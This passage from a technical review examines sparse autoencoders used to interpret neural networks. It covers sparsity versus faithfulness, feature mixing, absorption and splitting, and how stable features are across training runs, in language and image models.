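The result also depends on the retraining method and the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff used the same penalty but restricted the update to a low-rank change of the weights, the number of active features almost doubled, to 143.8. When they gave every sentence a box of radius 0.1, retraining reduced the median bound from 320 to 95, but with a radius of 0.01 it raised the bound from 11 to 30. They treat the sparser SAE as more interpretable without measuring whether its features are easier to understand.

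Even after retraining, the algorithm could guarantee only that two or three of an activation's 20 strongest features would stay among the top 20 throughout the box. GPT-2 may be part of the reason, since swapping a single synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. If the model responds differently to two sentences, a faithful SAE should not give them the same features. Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE whose active features never changed would be perfectly robust but useless.

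### Would a Rashomon set of decompositions be enough?

The ranking theorem is about explanations that must hold for many networks, but an auditor usually has only one. If retraining produces a network that relies on something else, a good explanation should change with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats it as a problem that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a Rashomon set, since another training run could give an equally good model with entirely different internals. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about models in general, but the auditor has to decide whether a particular network is safe, even if its training run was arbitrary.

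The theorem's contradiction no longer follows if we replace the many models with many decompositions of one network. Suppose that decompositions D and D′ are equally faithful, but D has a single feature for refusing requests while D′ has several. This resembles the Rashomon property, but in the theorem a fixed ranking of inputs had to be wrong about some model. Here there is only one network, and D describes it as well as D′ does, so a method that always returns D is both faithful and stable. Researchers could build such a method by fixing the random seed.

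That would obviously be cheating, since another team could fix a different seed and always get D′. To turn this complaint into an impossibility theorem, we would need three premises:

- D and D′ are equally faithful on every test that matters, and not just equal in reconstruction error.
- They disagree about something the auditor needs to know.
- The method may not choose between them by an arbitrary convention, such as a favourite seed.

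A method that returned a single decomposition would then break one of these conditions. For instance, if activations are spread evenly in all directions of a plane, a dictionary and a rotated copy of it have the same reconstruction error, and a rule that treats all directions alike gives no way to choose between them. Reporting only what the equally good decompositions have in common would be the equivalent of allowing ties. Real activations are not this symmetrical, though, and a further test or a preference for shorter descriptions might settle the choice.

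Nobody seems to have established all three premises for a real language model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines a Rashomon set of explanations and proves, under its assumptions, that the set is not empty. So at least one faithful and useful explanation exists, but the proof doesn't show that there are several or that they disagree. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the circuits researchers find in a network can change substantially when they use different examples of the same concept. This is evidence of disagreement, but the circuits may not be equally faithful, because some may fit the examples used to find them and fail on others. SAEs that differ because of their seeds may also not be equally faithful.

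### What carries over from the other theorems

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to an SAE itself, because an SAE does not score the inputs to a model. It could apply at a later step, if an auditor uses Integrated Gradients to estimate which SAE features affect an answer. The features then take the place of the inputs, and the scores may be no better than guesses about what would happen if a feature were slightly stronger. The auditor can avoid this by changing the feature's strength and running the model.

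The idea behind the proof applies more generally, since nobody can tell two networks apart using only a summary that they share. This does not rule out a faithful decomposition. In the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, the components add up to the original weights, so two networks with different weights cannot have the same full set of components. But they could share the few components that a researcher has time to read.

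The impossible trinity carries over most directly, because it already concerns a fixed function. An SAE applies the same function to every activation, so it is consistent in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Suppose a description is interpretable only if it uses at most 50 active features. The SAE must then be wrong about some activation, unless 50 features from its dictionary are enough to rebuild each activation exactly.

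This is true, but we learn very little from it. The error could be tiny, and someone would have to study the network to find out whether the exception holds. The number of active features is also only a rough substitute for legibility. A more useful theorem would give the smallest error any dictionary could achieve at each level of sparsity.

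## Does a sparser, more legible description have to be less faithful?

Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem for a real language model, so researchers estimate the relationship by experiment. They train several SAEs with different L0 targets and plot each one's reconstruction error against its L0. They usually take this plot to mean that any reasonably low L0 is a legitimate choice, and that a sparser description is less accurate.

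### Why the curve slopes

Fix a dictionary, and let E_k be the smallest reconstruction error it can reach with at most k active features. A reconstruction that uses at most 20 features also respects a limit of 21, so raising the limit can never make the best error worse:

E_{k+1} ≤ E_k.

If an activation is made of three perpendicular features of length one, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the strengths left out. The error is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 with no features, 5 with the strongest, 1 with the strongest two, and 0 with all three. Each added feature removes less error than the one before, so the curve starts steep and then flattens.

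The inequality still holds if we choose the best dictionary separately for each limit. So no method can remove the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, except where loosening the limit doesn't reduce the error. But this only tells us about legibility and faithfulness if sparsity tracks legibility and reconstruction error tracks faithfulness.

They do not always track them well. He and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of two small Qwen3 models, on the main activation passed from layer to layer, the output of the MLP sublayer, and the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens. For their SAEs, the curve is almost flat when faithfulness is measured by variance explained, but it slopes when faithfulness is measured by the model's predictions.

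Results also varied by layer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the main activation preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next three, and then gradually improved over the remaining layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, where SAEs worked best depended on the measure. SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained notably less variance than SAEs on attention outputs, but SAEs on MLP outputs better preserved the model's predictions.

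### The cost in training compute

A rise in prediction loss is hard to interpret by itself, so in 2024 Lucius Bushnaq argued for converting it into training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best reported result he knew of was a tenth, for GPT-4.

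The conversion uses a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute C:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are fitted constants. If inserting an SAE raises the loss from L to L′, the model performs like one trained with this fraction of its compute:

((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

With E = 1.7 and α = 0.15, chosen for illustration, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 leaves 15% of the compute, while a rise from 4.0 to 4.1 leaves 75%. The same increase is much more serious in a strong model because its loss is already close to the floor. The estimate is also sensitive to E. If E is 1.6, the rise from 2.0 to 2.1 leaves 23%, and if E is 1.8, it leaves 7%. People who agreed with Bushnaq's general point noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and one person replied that SAEs might be useful even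 with this much degradation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports newer measurements of the loss increase for nine models, ranging from 0.08 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. Four of the nine are Pythia models, which allows a comparison without a scaling law. Pythia-6.9B with its SAE has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about five times as much compute. On this rough comparison, adding the SAE cancels the benefit of about four fifths of that compute. The effect is smaller for the smaller models, and Pythia-160M with an SAE still has a much lower loss than Pythia-70M.

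Part of this loss increase comes from the SAE's design. The same experiments include a bypass that restores the activations' main direction of variation instead of leaving the SAE to reconstruct it. The bypass cut the loss increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-6.9B it cut the increase by 11%, just enough to put the model ahead of Pythia-1.4B again. However, the SAE no longer explains the bypassed direction, so that direction must be explained some other way.

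*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) narrows the gap by adapting the model to the SAE. This is reasonable if the goal is a model that people can understand. It is riskier for an auditor, because the SAE then describes the adapted model, and someone has to check that the adaptation did not change the behaviour under investigation.

### How a wrong dictionary can win

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with too few active features learns the wrong ones. If they are right, the low-L0 end of the curve has a worse problem than the trade-off and poor measurement described so far. In their simulation with 50 known features, a trained SAE with L0 limited to 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct features (4.88).

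Two features are enough to see why. Say that a network stores "poetry" as the arrow (1, 0) and "French" as (0, 1). In the data, 40% of passages are English poems, 40% are French poems and 20% are English prose, so the activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The SAE may use only one feature at a time. If that feature has direction d, of length one, the squared error on an activation x is

‖x‖² − (x · d)².

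The correct dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). It rebuilds English poems exactly, but on a French poem it has to leave out one of the two features, which gives an error of 1. A second dictionary tilts the poetry feature towards French, so that it points along (0.6, 0.4), rescaled to length one.

| Passage | Share of data | Error, correct feature | Error, mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| English poem | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
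| French poem | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| English prose | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed feature is somewhat wrong about every poem, but its average error is less than half that of the correct one. These numbers come from an example by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The result doesn't depend on French appearing only in poems. If English poems, French poems and French prose each make up 30% of the data, the correct dictionary has an average error of 0.3 and the mixed one has 0.115.

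Training would not stay at the correct dictionary even if it started there. Tilt feature i towards feature j by a small amount ε. The average error then changes by about

−2ε × P × (average product of the two strengths),

where P is how often i is active while j is present but cut off by the limit. Any harm the tilt does elsewhere is proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always pays. In the first poem example, a tilt of 0.1 already lowers the average error from 0.4 to 0.325.

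A simulation with five features confirmed this. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so an average of two were present at once, making the true L0 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the SAE mixed some of it into all of them. It mixed in a negative amount when the feature tended not to occur with the others, so a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. The SAE did not mix uncorrelated features, although under the theorem mixing requires only that features sometimes occur together. The theorem assumes a simplified SAE with no offsets, which may explain the difference.

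Too high an L0 also caused mixing in the 50-feature simulation, but did less damage. With L0 at 18, many features were still correct, while with L0 at 5 every one was affected. An SAE that began training with too high an L0 recovered when it was lowered to the correct value, 11, but one that began with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

Real language models come with no list of correct features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect checks. They measured how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, since mixing the same component into many features makes them more alike. They also ran over 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a property of the text from a handful of SAE features. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where the directions start to become much more alike. Most of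 the public SAEs they examined have an L0 below 100.

This is decent evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it does not establish that each model has one right L0. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, as expected if different features need different thresholds.

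If they are right, raising L0 from 50 to 200 would improve the reconstruction and also make each feature cleaner, so there would be no trade-off in that range between faithfulness and the legibility of a single feature. But a person reading the whole description of a token would have to get through 200 features instead of 50, however good the dictionary is.

### Splitting and absorption

The first poem example has an even better dictionary, with one feature for English poems, (1, 0), and one for French poems, (1, 1) rescaled to length one. It rebuilds every activation exactly with a single active feature, although it has no feature for French and none for poetry in general. If later layers use "poetry" and "French" separately, this dictionary is a misleading account of the network. But the activations would be the same if the network treated English poems and French poems as two unrelated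 categories, so we can't tell from reconstruction error and L0 whether the dictionary is misleading.

Researchers see something similar in real SAEs. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature from a smaller one with several narrow features. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A feature for words starting with S is inactive on the word "short", because a feature for "short" also represents the fact that the word starts with S.

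*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective alone produces both absorption and splitting. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and let "labrador" add (0, 1), so a labrador's activation is (1, 1). With one feature for each, a labrador needs two features of strength 1, and the penalty on strengths is 2. A single labrador feature pointing along (1, 1) needs strength √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally exact, L0 is lower and the penalty is smaller. So the SAE does better if "dog" is inactive on labradors, which is absorption. If the SAE has enough features to give every breed its own, the general "dog" feature disappears, which is splitting.

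Dorrell proves that, for SAEs with an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of feature strengths, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. All labradors are dogs, so the dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador" unchanged. The SAE would therefore lose the general feature even if the network used the general concept. Raising L0 may not help, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations did not test hierarchies; each of their features could occur without the others. A TopK SAE has no penalty on feature strengths, but absorbing "dog" into "labrador" still frees one of its k active slots for another feature.

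Dorrell tested the condition on about 14 million pairs of features from an SAE for GPT-2. No pair violated it on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on, but some did on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature was active on islands and beaches in ordinary text but on nested indentation in code. Whenever it was active in code, a second feature, for stray spaces, was active too. Labels based on web text could therefore badly mislead an auditor who applies the SAE to an agent that writes code.

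Splitting also has no natural end. Consider an activation that uses two features, with strengths a and b and directions u and v of length one. By the triangle inequality,

‖au + bv‖ ≤ a + b,

so one new feature pointing straight at the activation rebuilds it at the same or a lower penalty. With an unlimited dictionary, one optimal solution therefore gives each data point its own feature. Such an SAE would have an L0 of 1 and very little error, close to a perfect score on both axes of the standard plot. It would also be a lookup table, from which nobody could learn anything about how the network treats new inputs.

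A mild form of this appears in a toy experiment published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The training data repeated one input p many times, and a transcoder learned a feature of the form ReLU(λ p · x − b), which activates when the input x closely matches p and then outputs p. This feature is faithful if the underlying model also memorised p, but otherwise it reflects the transcoder's training data rather than the model's computation.

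### Equal error can hide different losses

Two SAEs with the same L0 and the same error can lose different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one feature per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25.

We then ask two questions. The first has the answer 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and the second question has the answers reversed. To answer each one, we fit a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, as is common when researchers test what information activations contain. If the relevant coordinate has size t, and the penalty is 0.5, the prediction for the activation whose answer is 1 comes out as

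t² / (t² + 1).

This value is 0.5 for both questions with the original activations. With the first SAE's reconstructions, it is 0.69 for the first question and 0.5 for the second. With the second SAE's, it is 0.5 for the first question and 0.69 for the second. Each SAE is perfectly faithful on one question and off by 0.19 on the other, so neither is better overall.

The difference here is small and exists only because of the penalty. An unpenalised predictor would rescale the coordinate and get both questions right. But an SAE can also lose the answer to a question entirely. Suppose the activations are the four points (±1, ±1), and one SAE keeps only the first coordinate while another keeps only the second. Both have a squared error of 1 on every activation, but each loses all the information needed to answer one of the questions. If the first coordinate represents the language of a text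 and the second represents whether the model is withholding something, the choice of SAE would matter a great deal to an auditor.

Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that rewards preserving such predictions. Over three pairs of runs, the new SAEs distorted the predictions 10.6% to 11.4% less than ordinary ones, with slightly lower reconstruction error and about the same L0. The gain varied across randomly chosen questions. The new SAE was clearly better on 67% to 69% of them and clearly worse on 9% to 10%, with no clear difference on the rest.

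The improvement also did not extend to every other measure of faithfulness. GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original model's with the new reconstructions than with the old ones. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a standard test where the model must identify which of two named people receives something. In one pair of SAEs for another small model, probes limited to five features also did slightly worse with the new SAE.

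An SAE can also be trained to favour questions chosen in advance. Using artificial data, Deshpande specified which family of questions the training should protect, and the median distortion on new questions from that family fell by 25%, with no measured decline in reconstruction quality. This could suit an auditor who already knows what to look for, but it does not protect questions about problems nobody has thought of.

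### Reconstructing an untrained network

Good reconstruction doesn't show that there was anything worth finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three image networks, using about 910,000 CT and MRI images. BiomedParse had learned from medical images and DINOv3 from general ones. The third network was untrained, with the same design as BiomedParse but random weights.

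Depending on the settings, the SAEs explained between 89% and 94% of the variance for BiomedParse and between 59% and 92% for the random network. The researchers also used the SAE features to classify the anatomy in the images and scored the results by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best SAEs reached about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3, compared with about 0.91 for either network's original activations. The random network's SAEs reached only 0.61 to 0.65.

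Those SAEs may still have been quite faithful to a network whose activations held little usable information about anatomy. We can't check, because Wesp and colleagues give no score for the random network's original activations. The result does show that variance explained cannot distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has not. Among the trained networks, too, DINOv3 had the worse reconstructions, at 65% to 84% of variance, but the better classification.

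Wesp and colleagues also ranked 32 SAE settings per network on classification and on a rough measure of legibility, which checks whether the ten images that activate a feature most strongly show the same few organs. They see a trade-off, since the most legible setting for DINOv3 ranked only 11th on classification. But the second most legible setting, which used the same dictionary sizes with twice as many active features, ranked 14th, so the sparser SAE was better on both measures. The same was true for BiomedParse, where one setting ranked second on legibility and third on classification, while a less sparse one ranked third and sixth.

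## Do repeated runs find the same parts?

An SAE trained with a different seed may return a different dictionary, so a feature that an auditor relies on could be partly an accident of one run.

### Matching two dictionaries

A feature's position in a dictionary means nothing, so researchers first have to pair up the features of the two dictionaries. The simplest way is to give each feature its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, by cosine similarity, but several features may then get the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers then either count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, or average the similarity over all pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the average as a standard measure. For two dictionaries of n features each, it is

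(1/n) Σ |cos(a_i, b_σ(i))|,

where σ is the best pairing and b_σ(i) is the partner of feature a_i.

Two runs can have the same average cosine similarity between paired features but share different numbers of features. The average is 0.5 when half the pairs are identical and the other half are perpendicular, so half the features are shared. It is also 0.5 when every pair is 60 degrees apart and no feature is shared.

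A threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient, since it lets two features be 46 degrees apart. At that angle, only about half of one feature's squared length lies along the other. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. Features with high similarity also tend to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how alike the automatic descriptions of paired features were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 had an average rating of 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

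### Same data, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on an MLP sublayer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the other SAE whether they paired features by encoder weights or by decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

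Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs, which penalize the sum of feature strengths, overlapped more than TopK SAEs even at the same sparsity. This may partly explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found over 90% of features shared for GPT-2.

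Some of the unshared features are easy to understand. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments of longer words. Features shared by more runs had better descriptions on average, but any single run will miss some legible features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

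### How much do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to recur carry little of the signal. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. The 52% looks better than the 42% above, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different model, and compared only decoder directions.

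They then removed some stable features from the reconstructions. In a separate test, they removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Removing the stable features lowered the variance explained and worsened the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones did. The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

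Individual features can vary from run to run even when the region they occupy does not. In an experiment with artificial data, 80 of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The runs tended to find the plane but divide it up differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run also spanned much the same region as those of another. But the effective dimension of that region was about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features, so we should expect a lot of overlap anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their evidence does not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

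The small average effect of unstable features on ordinary text should not reassure an auditor much, because a feature that responds only to the rare trigger of a hidden behaviour would also have little effect there. Rare features are also less stable. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common group.

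Measuring stability can reveal a failure that automated interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### More data brings back more of the same features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and compared the resulting SAEs with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, shared 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47%. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs' reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions about as well as the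 reference did. So an SAE can be nearly as faithful as another by this measure even when most of its features are different.

Some of the differences are large. For example, one feature in a 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, especially ones about cancer. The feature matched to it in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

It is hard to judge how low 29% is, since two SAEs trained on the full data with different seeds might not share much more. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the starting weights differed. If the runs did share starting weights, changing the seed as well would probably reduce the overlap further.

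Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, a run on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as a run on all of it. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features, and either assumption could fail.

### Why runs end in different places

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can get stuck. Suppose a network has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are never present together, and an SAE has room for two. The ideal SAE gives each its own feature and has no error. In another solution, the SAE's first feature is active with strength 1 on both and outputs (½, ½), while its second feature is never active. The squared error is then ½ on each activation, or 1 in total.

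Small changes to the output don't reduce the total error. If the output moves to (0.6, 0.4), the error on (1, 0) falls to 0.32, but the error on (0, 1) rises to 0.72, and the total rises to 1.04. With the output at (½, ½), a strength of 1 is the best choice for both inputs. The second SAE feature is never active, so training doesn't change it.

Tang and colleagues prove that a stopping point like this exists for every way of sorting the network's features into groups, if the encoder can produce the grouping and at least one group contains several features. There are 15 ways to group four features and 115,975 ways to group ten. An encoder may not be able to produce all of them, but runs with different seeds still have many places to stop. The theorem guarantees only that changing the encoder alone, or the decoder alone, brings no improvement at these points. Real training changes both together,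 so it may escape some of them.

They also show that a dictionary can reach zero error without containing any of the network's features if it has more features than the network does. More training would not help then, because there is no error left to reduce. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Either problem could explain this.

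The theory assumes that features are so rare that usually no more than one is present, but a real SAE has dozens active at once. The proposed remedy ties some of the SAE's features to directions that researchers already know. On artificial data with 1,000 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 88% of the other features with this remedy, up from 85% without it.

Song and colleagues are more hopeful, because of a theorem from the older literature on sparse coding. Suppose that no two combinations of at most k features produce the same activation, and that a dictionary rebuilds a sufficiently varied dataset exactly with k features at a time. Any other dictionary that does the same must then contain the same features, up to their order and scale. But the theorem's dataset contains

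k × (number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary)²

activations. With 16 features and k = 3, this comes to 3 × 560² = 940,800. With 16,384 features and k = 64, no dataset could be large enough.

In practice, less data can be enough. With 16 true features, 50,000 activations and a dictionary of exactly the right size, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features. In another experiment, SAEs with 160 features for 80 true ones still reached 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the spare features could represent the same activations in different ways. With 80 features for 800 true ones, similarity between runs was 0.60. Nobody knows the right size for a real language model, or whether there is one.

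### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

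SAE stitching tests for completeness. An SAE's reconstruction is the sum of its features' contributions, so researchers can add a feature from a large SAE to a small one and see whether the error goes up or down. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) and the small SAE rebuilds it as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a feature that contributes (0, 0.9) reduces the error to 0.01, so the small SAE was missing information. But if the activation is (1, 0), the small SAE rebuilds it as (0.9, 0), and the added feature contributes another (0.9, 0), the error rises from 0.01 to 0.64 because the small SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice.

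When Leask and colleagues added features to the small SAE one at a time, those with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in it mostly reduced the error, and closer ones mostly increased it. They therefore used 0.7 as the dividing line for GPT-2. They added the novel features directly. They linked each of the others to its close relatives in the small SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole, so that nothing was counted twice. They moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

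Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and part of their error comes from the information they leave out. However, the similarity cutoff for calling a feature novel is only a rule of thumb, and for Gemma 2 it was set at 0.4.

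Some features of large SAEs resembled several features of a smaller SAE. A single feature for "blue square", like one for French poems, makes a description sparser than two separate features would, but it is not atomic because it combines two concepts.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of another SAE. The original had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

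This is good evidence that the large SAE's features share structure. It is weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" from those parts, since a single unit for Einstein could also point partly towards science and Germany. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and some of its splits look odd. For example, it split a feature for the Android operating system into parts that included Californian cities.

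Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible when each size can be scored on a known task, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such score and may have to search dictionaries of several sizes.

### Can stability be bought?

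Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. The table shows the versions with about 60 active features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% |
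| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% |

Within this group, more stability does come with worse reconstruction (last two columns). Among TopK SAEs, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 0.862 to 0.902 and reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50%. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most SAEs are too sparse, the more reproducible settings may also be the less correct ones.

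Song and colleagues rank the types differently. They found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, and TopK had an average similarity of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. But they used the settings that gave each type its highest consistency, and their ReLU SAE had many rarely active features that lowered its average. The ranking evidently depends on the settings and the measure.

Other methods do better than the table suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and was more stable. The main drawback was having to train several SAEs to get one.

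*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts where feature directions can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the method first summarises the data as 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from its average. On DINOv2, an image network, the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance with an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 89.5% and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

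That is a very small sacrifice, but part of the gain may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres with no randomness, so runs that use the same centres also start with the same directions, a little like runs with a fixed seed.

The method did do better on a test with known answers, in which each image was a collage of four objects and the SAE needed a single feature to detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would score roughly 70%. Convex NMF, an older method, was just as stable as the archetypal SAE but scored only 76% and explained 55% of the variance, so a method can be very consistent and still describe the network poorly.

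Increasing stability can also reduce coverage. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with a small penalty on large weights. Among features still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty switched off about 90% of the dictionary, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 features in use, so the number of recurring features rose from at most 330 to about 600. Steering worked about twice as often, but only 185 of 300 sampled features received a valid description, compared with all 300 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same effect.

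### Should consistency come first?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency a priority and report it routinely. If features recur, other teams can replicate a finding and reuse the labels instead of starting again with each new SAE. Consistency also gives outsiders some reason to trust features from an SAE trained on private data. They answer the objection that SAE features are only a pragmatic decomposition by arguing that such a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that a single run is good enough for exploration, but think claims about safety need a measured level of consistency.

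This is a good reason to measure consistency, but a weaker reason to maximise it. On consistency alone, convex NMF would score very well, and a network's own neurons would score perfectly because they are the same each time someone examines the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features.

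Older interpretation methods have similar problems. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested feature-importance rankings, clustering and dimension reduction on 25 standard tabular datasets. They repeated each analysis on 100 random subsets of the data and measured how much the results agreed. For the rankings, they found no association between stability and the accuracy of the model's predictions. On several datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed widely in stability.

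The most stable method varied by dataset. On a dataset of DNA sequences, one way of ranking inputs with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an overlap of over 0.9 between repeats, while every other method scored below 0.3. Simple models such as linear regression are easier to read than complex ones, but they were not reliably more stable.

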